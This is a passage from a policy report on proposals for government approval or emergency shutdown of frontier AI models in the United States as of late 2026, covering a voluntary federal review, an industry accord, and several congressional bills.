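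The essay also argues that approval favours big companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, over start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The 2026 plans partly address this. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Anthropic's framework, according to Baker Botts, applies only to companies that make very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. But exemptions by size assume that smaller developers build less dangerous models, and better tools or cheaper training could let a small company build a dangerous one.

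Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because an industry has few firms, which a regulator can get to know. The concentration that critics fear may therefore help make approval workable. An agency could try to protect small developers by paying for their tests, but it would still have to find those developers.

The essay's remaining objection is that requiring approval might be an unconstitutional "prior restraint" under the First Amendment, because models produce speech. Drug approval is no guide on this question, since drugs don't produce speech.

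### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

An executive order in June set up a voluntary review in which developers could give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The administration completed the testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

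In May, while the order was still under discussion, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight. Such a review also isn't approval regulation by Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because the data don't inform any decision the government can enforce. It could still be useful if officials find a flaw and the developer chooses to fix it.

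The White House accord of 29 September, which six companies signed, is also voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can still shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that didn't sign. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

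Congress had many bills before it but had not enacted an approval regime. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. The main proposals differ most in who could stop a model and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds or timing | Position in late 2026 |
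|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approval before deployment, and power to disable a dangerous system later | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | After a system causes certain catastrophic incidents | Its sponsor planned to press for it |
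| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk above a high threshold | Private draft |

Only the first of these bills resembles drug approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), it would also ban superintelligence permanently and carry prison terms of up to 20 years for some violators. The other three would let companies release models without prior permission but give the government power to stop them in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's power would apply earliest, because it covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the kill-switch bill would also require companies to keep the technical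 ability to shut their systems down. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't shut down other people's copies.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only less strict state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
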